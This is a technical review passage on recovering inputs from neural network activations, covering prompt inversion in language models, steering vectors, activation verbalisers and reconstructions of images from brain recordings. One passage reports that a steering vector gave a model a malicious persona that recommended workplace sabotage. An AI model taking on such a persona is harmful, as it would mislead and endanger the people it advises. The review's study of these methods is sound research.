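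The proof considers two different prompts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights θ:

g(θ) = ‖f(s; θ) − f(s′; θ)‖²

The network's components are real-analytic, meaning near every point they equal their Taylor series. So g is real-analytic too, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, θ² − θ is zero only at 0 and 1, and a random θ almost surely misses both.

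We therefore need only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can give those tokens different embeddings and pass them through the layers unchanged. If the prompts differ in length, their last tokens can have different position codes. If they differ only at an earlier token, an attention head, the component that carries information between positions, can copy that token's information to the last position. Random weights thus give a given pair the same activation with probability zero. Because the number of pairs is finite, the probability that at least one pair shares an activation is also zero.

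Nikolaou and colleagues show that training does not move the weights onto the exceptional set, except from a set of starting points that itself has zero volume in weight space. This is because a gradient step cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

The theorem needs smooth activation functions, such as GELU or tanh, so it does not cover rectified units. Someone could also build a network that violates it, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the theorem describes an idealised network, because computers store weights with limited precision. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions directly. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each test and found no collisions in six models. They then tried every possible next token after the ten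 prompts with the closest activations, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

The guarantee applies only to inputs made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that an arbitrary generated input that reproduces a model's output need not resemble the original. A search that never returns to real tokens can therefore match an activation without identifying the prompt.

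### SipIt: recovery one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, uses the activations at every position of one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens there until one reproduces it. It then keeps that token and does the same at each later position in turn. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials. An exhaustive search using only the last activation might need 10⁹⁴ trials. By the theorem, the last activation is also unique to its prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave the question of how to invert it efficiently to future work.

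Gradient descent decides the order of the trials. SipIt keeps a continuous embedding for the current position and takes a gradient step on the squared error

½‖F(e) − h_t‖²

where h_t is the target activation at position t and F(e) is the activation that the embedding e produces there after the tokens recovered so far. It then ranks the untried tokens by their distance from e and runs the nearest one through the network. A poor gradient can delay the right token but cannot exclude it, because SipIt would eventually try the whole vocabulary. Local minima and bad rounding therefore cost time, not accuracy.

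In GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including ten made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour per prompt. HardPrompts, a gradient method for finding approximate prompts, recovered none. In Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt tried around 270 tokens per position, about 0.2 per cent of the model's 128,255-token vocabulary.

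### Rounding only at the end

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied a search closer to ordinary feature inversion. They also worked through GPT-2 Small's positions in order, but at each position they let the embedding move freely until the search ended. They used Adam to minimise the mean squared error between the predicted and target activations at the last layer. They then ran the tokens nearest to the final embedding through the network, starting with the closest, and accepted the first whose activation matched the target closely enough. If none did, they took the nearest token.

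Each prompt was the first ten tokens of a web page. The table shows the results for two settings and for Słowikowski and Majewski's own run of SipIt.

| Search | Steps per token | Candidates per token | Exact recovery, main test | Exact recovery, same 100 prompts | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,000 | 66.9% of 450 | 73% | 17.8 s |
| High accuracy | Up to 2,000 | Up to 10,000 | 97.5% of 200 | 96% | 30.6 s |
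| SipIt | Until a match | Until a match | – | 100% | 0.65 s |

The baseline recovers 66.9 per cent of prompts in full. Because one wrong token makes the whole prompt count as a failure, the chance of recovering each token is higher, at about 96 per cent when all the earlier ones are right.

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise to 97.5 per cent to the larger number of candidates. But the number of steps also doubled, and a separate test with 2,000 candidates reached about 84 per cent with 2,000 steps. Both changes probably helped. Ten thousand candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so in the hardest cases the gradient search did little more than narrow the set of possible tokens, and comparing activations identified the right one.

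The most frequent errors involved common function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of", "and" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such tokens lie close together, so a small error in the continuous embedding is enough to select the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits have more isolated embeddings and were easier to recover. This explanation is plausible, but the published counts make the difference look larger than it is. Common words would appear often in a list of errors even if all tokens were equally hard to recover, and a wrong token can cause further errors because every later position then has the wrong prefix. The 149 or so failed prompts contained 542 wrong tokens, or between three and four each on average.

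Someone who does not know the original text can also tell whether the search recovered it correctly and, if not, where it first went wrong. After rounding, Słowikowski and Majewski ran each chosen token through the network and measured its remaining error. These errors summed to about 10⁻¹¹ over a correctly recovered prompt. When a prompt contained a mistake, the sum rose sharply at the first wrong token and was roughly ten orders of magnitude larger by the end.

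The paper presents this signal as an advantage over SipIt, but a failed SipIt search is also detectable, because SipIt tests tokens with the same kind of error and finds no match. SipIt is also 27 to 47 times faster, since it tests a real token at every step and stops at the first match. The continuous search mainly adds a record of how the embedding approached the right token or missed it.

Słowikowski and Majewski did not test noisy activations, and they list added noise as future work.

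### How much noise the gaps allow

The activations of prompts are isolated points, so a noisy activation almost surely matches none of them. Recovery then means finding the prompt whose activation is closest, and its success depends on how far apart the prompts' activations are.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still recovers the prompt if, at every position, the noise is shorter than half the smallest distance between any two candidate tokens' activations, because the noisy activation is then closer to the right candidate than to any other. Von Strauss shows that half this distance is also the largest disturbance that can never give two prompts the same activation, since a larger one could move the two closest activations to their midpoint.

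The smallest distances that Nikolaou and colleagues found between prompts in their sample give an idea of the scale.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

These are distances between whole prompts, not between candidate tokens that follow the same prefix, and a larger sample would contain closer pairs.

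The half-gap condition is much stricter than necessary for random noise. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 6.4. That is about 20 times the limit of 0.31, half the last-layer gap of 0.62. But the noise causes confusion with a given rival 0.62 away only if its component towards that rival exceeds 0.31, or 3.1σ, which happens about 0.1 per cent of the time. With many equally close rivals, the chance of an error would be higher.

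To benefit from this, the search has to choose the nearest candidate instead of accepting the first one within a fixed tolerance. The right token would be about 6.4 from the noisy activation and the rival about 6.43, so a tolerance wide enough to accept the right token would usually accept the rival too. Finding the nearest candidate means running the whole vocabulary through the network at each position. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is nearly 500 times as many trials as SipIt used on average.

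At the first layer, where the smallest gap is 0.001, noise of σ = 0.1 would make the choice between the closest pair almost random. Recovery looks more robust to noise at deeper layers, the reverse of the usual pattern for images. However, activations grow with depth, and von Strauss found that the gaps stay roughly constant relative to the typical size of a layer's activations. Depth therefore helps if the noise has the same absolute strength in every layer, but probably not if it grows with the activations. Measuring the gaps under both kinds of noise might help explain why Onoo and colleagues could recover text from much noisier activations in BERT than in GPT-2.

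Storing numbers with fewer digits is a practical source of such disturbances. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the precision of the weights to 4 bits, and SipIt still recovered every token. That experiment tests noise only if the search compares the altered activations with those of the original network. If the same rounded network both produces the activations and is used to invert them, there is no noise.

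Noise also changes the error that Słowikowski and Majewski use as a warning signal. With σ = 0.1, the right token would leave a mean squared error of about 0.01 per position, or 0.1 over ten positions, instead of 10⁻¹¹. A wrong recovery might leave about twice that. The difference would still be easy to detect, because the average squared noise over the 7,680 numbers in ten GPT-2 activations varies randomly by only about 2 per cent. But the experimenter would have to know σ, and a threshold designed for clean activations would reject the right token.

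### When the residual changes the behaviour

Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost surely match no prompt. Their proof adapts Nikolaou and colleagues' argument to the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's natural activation. A steering vector is usually the difference between two average activations, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. The distance is therefore zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume, and Mishra and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights for which it is not zero. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one position, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

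Random noise too weak to affect the model would also produce an activation that matches no prompt, so this result alone does not distinguish steering from such noise. The proof concerns exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

Their inversion test is more informative because it compares behaviour as well as activations. The prompt recovered from the nearest tokens was usually the original one, and running it without steering always gave the model's ordinary behaviour. In one case, the steering vector gave the model a malicious persona, and the steered model recommended sabotage when asked how to get ahead at work. The search recovered the exact question from the steered activations, and the unsteered model answered it with advice about setting goals and building skills.

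Simple geometry explains how a strong intervention can leave the recovered prompt unchanged. Suppose the vector v is added at the matched layer, so that h = f(x) + v, and let d = f(x′) − f(x) be the difference between a rival prompt's activation and the original's. The rival is closer to h only if

v·d / ‖d‖ > ‖d‖ / 2

so the component of v towards the rival has to exceed half the gap between them. In a layer of 2,048 numbers, a vector of length 10 in a random direction has a typical component of only 0.22 towards any one rival. Steering vectors are not random, but they can likewise be long without pointing towards another token's activation. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, even strong steering left the activations closest to those of roughly the original prompt.

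Everything that changed the model's behaviour is then in the residual. An experimenter who dismissed the residual as noise and read only the recovered text would conclude that nothing had happened. They can check by running the rest of the network once from h and once from f(x̂). If the outputs differ, the residual affects the model's behaviour.

The evidence comes from ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might behave differently, but these examples show that a correct recovery can miss the part of an activation that matters.

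### What inputs with similar activations share

Recovering the exact prompt also says little about which parts of it an activation represents strongly. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, approached this by collecting many inputs with similar activations and looking for what they had in common. For a target activation z and a tolerance ε, they study the set

{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

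where D is a measure of distance. If every sentence in the set is about John but the sentences otherwise differ, the activation mainly represents that the subject is John.

Huang and colleagues generated these inputs with a trained decoder and used the original network to check each one's distance from the target. They made the samples more varied by adding noise to the activation and choosing less probable tokens more often.

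In one experiment, a two-layer network counted how often a given letter appeared in a string. In the example, the letter was g and the string contained three of them. Partway through the first layer, g was also the letter to count in all the nearby samples, but some samples with four g's were closer to the target than others with three. By the end of that layer, only samples with three g's remained within the tolerance. In the second layer, at the position where the network gives its answer, the nearby samples still had a count of three, but the letter counted was often c or m instead of g. The network had kept the count and largely dropped the letter, which it no longer needed. Huang and colleagues confirmed the count's route through the network by replacing activations with those from a slightly different string and measuring the effect on the answer.

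They also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people and break off just as one gives something to the other, so the model should continue with the recipient's name. For one attention head and one such sentence, every nearby sample had "Justin" as the name that should come next, while other details varied. This agreed with what earlier researchers had inferred about that head from various specialised experiments.

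By the injectivity theorem, a layer's activation almost surely identifies the whole prompt. This is compatible with the claim that a network has dropped a letter, because that claim is made only up to a tolerance. The letter may still shift the activation slightly, so an exact activation can reveal it even when noise would hide it. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that information a method fails to read from an activation is still there. This is true of exact activations, but neither an experimenter nor later layers can make practical use of a difference far smaller than the noise.

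Huang and colleagues chose the tolerance ε by varying it until the samples had a clear common theme, which is partly a matter of judgement. For a noisy response, the noise level can be used to set the tolerance. Under Gaussian noise, keeping the samples whose squared-error loss is within 3σ² of the lowest retains every input that makes the response at least about a twentieth as probable as the best input does. The decoder must still find those inputs. In one case study, Huang and colleagues checked whether any kinds of input were missing by listing all the possibilities.

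### Descriptions that add nothing to the text

Instead of recovering an input, a researcher can give an activation to a second language model, called a verbaliser, and ask it for a description or an answer to a question. The description might reveal something about how the first model, the target, processes its input. But the verbaliser might just reconstruct the input text and answer using what it learned in its own training.

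Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using questions such as which currency a country uses. Given activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a trained verbaliser called LIT answered an average of 64 per cent of questions correctly across six sets. An ordinary copy of the same model, given only the original text, also scored 64 per cent. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without further training, scored 38 per cent.

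Li and colleagues then trained a decoder to recover the input text from the activations of layer 15, and gave only the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy averaged 64 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for LIT on activations from the same layer. LIT did better on questions about athletes, but overall its answers gave no evidence that it used anything beyond the recoverable text. It may still have used other information in the activations, but these questions could not establish whether it did.

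Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by inventing people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies, and training only the target model on these facts. Both verbalisation methods then scored zero on all six kinds of question. In the reverse test, only the verbaliser had learned the facts, yet LIT still answered correctly 12 to 45 per cent of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but the verbaliser was evidently adding information that the target did not contain.

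Later work has tried to design tests that a verbaliser cannot pass just by recovering the input text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) evaluates verbalisers on information that is absent from that text. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still lists vague answers, invented details and the possibility of text recovery among the problems with such tools. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares two kinds of verbaliser on the same activations and finds that their answers share only a minority of their concepts.

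*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports stronger evidence that a description can contain information that is not in the text. It uses three fine-tuned copies of one model, each of which hints at a different secret word without saying it. All three copies received the same text, but a verbaliser made for the original model gave three different answers. If the verbaliser had only recovered the text, it would have given the same answer each time.

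Steered activations would allow a similar test. If we recover the same prompt from a steered and an unsteered activation, any consistent difference between their descriptions must come from the residual.

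## Inverting models of recorded brain activity

Neuroscientists can't read a brain's forward map from its wiring, so they fit one to recordings. They show an animal or a person thousands of images, record the responses, and train a network to predict them from the images. They call the trained network an encoding model, or sometimes a digital twin. To invert it, they fix its weights, use it as f, and search for a stimulus whose predicted response matches a recording h.

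Let r(x) be the average response over a great many presentations of x. The difference between recording and prediction then has two parts:

h − f(x) = [h − r(x)] + [r(x) − f(x)]

The first bracket is noise and the second is the model's error. Averaging repeated presentations reduces the noise but does not change the model's error. Suppose a neuron's average response to a stimulus of strength x is 2x, but the model has learned 1.8x. A stimulus of 9 produces an average response of 18, and inversion returns 10, however many repeats the experimenter averages. The residual is zero, so it does not reveal the error. Showing the animal a stimulus of 10 would reveal it, because the neuron would respond with 20 on average instead of 18.

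A mouse's running and arousal also change the responses of its visual cortex. If the model ignored them, the search would alter the film to fit their effects. Bauer and colleagues therefore gave their model the recorded running speed, pupil size and pupil position, and changed only the film during the search.

Early work inverted such models for one neuron at a time. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* generated images that set a neuron's predicted firing rate to a chosen level. Some neurons preferred local details and others more abstract features. But a single firing rate determines almost nothing about an image, so recovering what an animal saw takes thousands of neurons.

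### Showing the recovered image to the animal

In a 2022 bioRxiv preprint, Cobos and colleagues recorded about 8,200 neurons per mouse across four visual areas. Each mouse saw 5,000 natural images once, for half a second each. They trained a model on 4,500 of these images and used the other 500 to choose its settings. On 30 further images, its predictions correlated at 0.56 with the averaged responses. The model took images of 36 by 64 pixels, so there were more than three times as many neurons as pixels. A small change in the image can therefore reproduce at most 28 per cent of any noise that is independent across neurons.

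The next day, Cobos and colleagues showed the mice the recovered images 40 times each and the originals 60 times each, then compared the average responses to the two within that session. This comparison doesn't use the model, so it can reveal errors that don't show up in the residual. They ran the same test on reconstructions from five other methods.

| Method | Correlation with the original's pixels | Correlation with the original's neural response |
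|---|---|---|
| Linear regression from responses to pixels | 0.563 | 0.438 |
| Decoder with one hidden layer | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Deep decoder | 0.607 | 0.505 |
| Weighted sum of edge-like filters | 0.566 | 0.365 |
| Average of the best-fitting natural images | 0.514 | 0.468 |
| Gradient descent on the encoding model | 0.549 | 0.609 |

Inversion ranked second to last on pixels but first on neural responses. Training a decoder on pixel error rewards detail that the neurons may not respond to. Inversion also kept its advantage on neural responses in a second mouse, whose neurons were not used in the search. The correlation there was 0.58, compared with 0.49 for the deep decoder and 0.27 for unrelated images.

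Cobos and colleagues call their images metamers, but that overstates the match, since 0.609 is well below the 0.908 correlation between two sets of responses to the same original. Model error probably explains much of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the researchers enlarged the images and stretched their contrast to the full range before showing them. The mice therefore did not see exactly the images whose predicted responses had matched. Showing the originals with the same changes would measure how much this mattered.

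On handwritten digits, inversion did not do significantly better than the deep decoder (0.76 against 0.73). Searching over the 20 inputs of a generator trained on digits gave images almost identical to the originals. But that generator is a very strong prior, and Cobos and colleagues did not show these images to the mice.

Testing on the animal matters even for a very accurate model. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, warns that near-perfect prediction can hide a reliance on spurious correlations. Wang describes a similar test in which experimenters show an animal images designed to drive its neurons to specified levels of activity.

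### Films from a single presentation

Unlike Cobos and colleagues, who mostly inverted averages, Bauer and colleagues worked from single presentations. They used public data from Sensorium 2023, a competition to predict activity in the mouse visual cortex. The recordings covered about 8,000 neurons per mouse in roughly a fifth of the primary visual cortex. The winning model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.301 with single-trial activity, though the runner-up's had just 0.265. Bauer and colleagues retrained seven copies of the winning model, leaving out the films they planned to recover.

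They then reconstructed ten 10-second films from each of five mice by minimising the Poisson loss. The model takes 32 frames at a time, so they moved this window along the film in steps of eight frames and averaged the gradients. They also masked the parts of the screen that the recorded neurons did not cover. The average of the seven copies' reconstructions had a correlation of 0.569 with the true film across all pixels and frames.

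Averaging the seven films raised the correlation by 28 per cent over a single copy. The size of the gain gives a rough idea of where the errors came from. Suppose the films from different copies share a fraction ρ of their variance, and the rest is independent between copies. Averaging m films then multiplies the correlation with the true film by

1/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With ρ = 0.547, this gives gains of 13.7, 23.1 and 27.9 per cent for two, four and seven copies, close to the measured gains of 13.7, about 23 and 28.0 per cent. Under this simple model, about 45 per cent of the variance in a single film came from the particular copy or its search rather than from the recording. Bauer and colleagues likewise attribute most of the gain to removing fine speckle. More copies would help little, since even an unlimited number would raise the correlation only to about 0.60. Averaging cannot remove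 noise in the recording, which is the same for every copy, or any errors that come from the copies' shared design and training data.

Using fewer neurons also lowered the correlation, by 10 per cent when half were removed and by 25 per cent when three quarters were removed. With about 1,000 neurons left, it was 0.344. A reviewer asked why 7,000 additional neurons improved the correlation so little. In their published reply, Bauer and colleagues cited redundancy, since many neurons respond to the same part of the screen, and the limited resolution of their method. They declined to draw conclusions about the neural code from how the correlation changed with the number of neurons.

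Another objection was that pixel correlation, the measure of success, may miss what matters to the mouse, because two films can produce similar neural responses and still differ in their pixels. Bauer and colleagues answered that their search did not use the true pixels, so pixel correlation is an independent check. They agreed that showing the films to the same animals would be the best alternative, but they had only public data. They added that even this test relies on average responses, which may not reflect what the neurons represented on one occasion.

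A reviewer also worried that the mask might have been fitted to the films it was used to score, which would have inflated the result, but Bauer and colleagues had fitted it to training films only. They conceded that films and still images require different data and models, and toned down their claim of a twofold improvement over earlier reconstructions of still images.

Bauer and colleagues could not tell whether a detail missing from a reconstruction was absent from the neurons' activity or lost by the model. To measure the limit of their procedure, they inverted the model's own predictions for the true films instead of the recordings, which removes noise and model error. The correlation rose only from 0.569 to 0.766, so the search and the details that the model ignores keep it well below 1 even then. The gap between the two correlations combines neural variability, measurement noise, model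 error and any real difference between the film and what the neurons represented. Adding realistic noise to the predicted responses before inverting them would show how much of this gap noise alone can cause.

Bauer and colleagues also took the film recovered from the recording and subtracted the one recovered from predicted responses. This cancels much of the search's effect on both films. They saw no clear pattern in the resulting error maps, apart from a possible shift of some moving edges, and could not tell whether the errors came from model failures or from genuine deviations in what the neurons represented.

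### Decoding a network's features from human scans

Human studies often invert brain activity less directly. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in each voxel. Researchers train decoders to predict from the scan how strongly each unit of an image network would respond to the picture the person saw, then look for an image that produces those activations. The forward map f is then the image network, which a computer can evaluate exactly. The noisy response h is the set of decoded activations, which contain the decoders' errors as well as noise from the brain and scanner.

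In *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* (2023), Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues applied this method to illusions. They trained decoders on scans of seven people looking at 3,200 natural pictures. The participants then saw, among other illusions, two sets of parallel lines offset by half a cycle. People see a line along the boundary between the sets, although the picture contains none. For their main results, Cheng and colleagues fed the decoded features of a late layer to a trained generator. They got qualitatively similar results using gradient descent on the pixels to match several layers, with an image prior.

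When the illusory line was at right angles to the real lines, the most prominent orientation in 61.1 per cent of 275 single-trial reconstructions was closer to the illusory line than to the real ones.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether noise in the decoded features could have created the extra line. They computed the network's clean activation for the illusory picture, added to each unit a random error drawn from that unit's errors in trials without an illusion, and generated images from the result. Almost none of these images were closer to the illusory orientation, and the difference from the brain-based images was significant in all seven participants.

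The control drew each unit's error independently, but decoders that use overlapping sets of voxels probably make correlated errors, which can add up to a coherent pattern where independent errors would cancel. Using the full set of errors from a single real trial would preserve these correlations. Still, noise unrelated to the stimulus should favour the illusory orientation only half the time, even if it completely obscured the real lines. If the trials are independent, 61.1 per cent is 3.7 standard errors above that. The illusory orientation was also less common when the picture had only three inducing lines, which weakens the illusion, and in parts of the image away from the boundary.

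### Reconstructions that owe little to the brain

Some images recovered from fMRI look almost like photographs. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* that much of this realism comes from the image generator and from similarities between training and test pictures. They re-examined two methods that decode text-related features and pass them to a text-to-image diffusion model.

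The developers of both methods had tested them on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans. The pictures that participants viewed fall into only about 40 clusters, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the test pictures come from the same clusters as the training pictures. When Shirakawa and colleagues left a whole cluster out of training, the decoders often failed to identify that cluster even once. On Deeprecon, a dataset designed to keep training and test categories separate, both methods produced realistic but wrong images, even for simple geometric shapes.

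They also shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroyed the information about which picture the person had seen. One of the methods still produced convincing matches. Its developers had it generate five images and keep the one most similar to the true picture, so the selection itself added information about that picture.

The problem can start before the generator. A linear decoder's output is always a weighted sum of the feature vectors in its training set:

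ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the feature vector of training picture i, and the scan determines only the weights mᵢ. If the second feature was twice the first in every training picture, the decoder will keep that ratio for any scan, including a shuffled one. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. It is a hidden prior in h, so it remains even if the search uses no image prior.

A common score can hide the failure. It measures how often the decoded features are closer to those of the true picture than to those of another test picture. Suppose the test set has two equally common categories, and a decoder can recognise only the category. It gets every comparison between categories right, and half of those within a category, so it scores 75 per cent.

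None of this rules out reconstruction from brain scans. Shirakawa and colleagues found that iCNN, which uses gradient descent to match decoded VGG19 features, gave faithful results on both datasets. When they gave each method the true features instead of decoded ones, iCNN produced images close to the originals, while the text-guided methods produced the right kind of scene but a different picture. Two members of the team had helped develop iCNN, and Deeprecon was collected for that earlier work, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence.

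Their simulations suggest that more varied training pictures would help more than additional pictures of the same kinds. The number of clusters the decoder needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, whereas the number needed to fill the whole feature space grows exponentially. Selecting different voxels for each feature, as Cheng and colleagues did, can also reduce the collapse. Bauer and colleagues avoided pretrained generators. They argue that if the brain is not encoding a coherent image, the reconstruction should fail instead of showing one.

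### The choice of encoding model

Even without a generator, the result depends on the experimenter's choice of encoding model, because different models ignore different changes to an image. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 1,280 models to scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, one for each combination of 80 pretrained image networks, eight people and two visual areas. The networks came from 15 families of architecture. For each target photograph, they searched for one image that preserved the predicted responses of all the models in a family, then tested it on the other families.

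Ono and colleagues scored the mismatch on a scale where 0 means identical predicted responses and 1 is the average squared difference between the predicted responses to two different photographs. The mismatch averaged 0.087 within the family that generated the image and 0.413 in other families. An image that fits a recording under one model may therefore fit it poorly under another model of the same brain. Averaging copies of a single architecture, as Bauer and colleagues did, cannot remove errors that all the copies share. Ono and colleagues matched predicted responses and did not scan anyone looking at the new images, so their results cannot show which family is closest to the brain.

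A related problem arises with simpler, linear "inverted encoding models", which recover the activity of hypothetical channels, each preferring a certain stimulus value, such as one orientation. Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018), in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, defend them as a measure of what a population of neurons represents, but accept that they cannot reveal how single neurons are tuned. *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus* replies that even the population measure is not unique. If channel activities c predict the voxel responses as Wc, activities Ac with weights WA⁻¹ predict the same responses for any invertible matrix A.

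This ambiguity doesn't affect a search over pixels, because both versions give the same f(x) and therefore the same recovered image. It becomes a problem if someone treats the encoding model's hidden units as features of the brain. The paper's remedy is to estimate the probability of each stimulus value given the recording.

### Perception, noise or model error

When a recovered picture contains something that the shown picture lacked, a different control tests each possible source.

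| Possible source | Control | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The search, or details the model ignores | Invert the model's predicted response to the true stimulus | The same difference appears |
| The prior or the training pictures | Invert shuffled recordings | The detail still appears |
| Noise | Repeat the presentation | The difference varies and shrinks in the average |
| Model error | Show the recovered stimulus to the same subject | Its average response differs from the original's |
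| Perception | Compare with a similar stimulus that does not cause the illusion, and ask what the subject saw | The difference follows the subject's reports |

Showing the same picture repeatedly cannot fully separate noise from perception, because attention can change between showings. The experimenter also needs a report or a behavioural response on every trial. If the differences in the recovered pictures vary with the reports when the picture shown is the same, noise unrelated to perception cannot fully explain them.

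Perception and model error are harder to separate, because an illusion can appear in the recovered picture only if the model fails to reproduce it. A perfect encoding model would predict the brain's response to the offset lines, including the illusion, so inverting that response could return the offset lines without the illusory one. Cheng and colleagues' method recovers the illusory line because their image network does not respond to it as it does to a real line, and because their decoders were trained on ordinary pictures. The illusion is therefore part of the mismatch between brain and model, and it is informative if the brain responds to the illusory line much as it responds to a real one.

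Cheng and colleagues tested this indirectly by showing the same people pictures with a real line in place of the illusory one. The two sets of reconstructions followed similar trends across visual areas, although the real line appeared more strongly in the early areas. The same decoders and generator produced both sets, which could make them look more alike than the brain responses were. Scanning people while they look at the reconstructions and comparing the scans directly, as Cobos and colleagues did with neural responses in mice, would avoid that problem.
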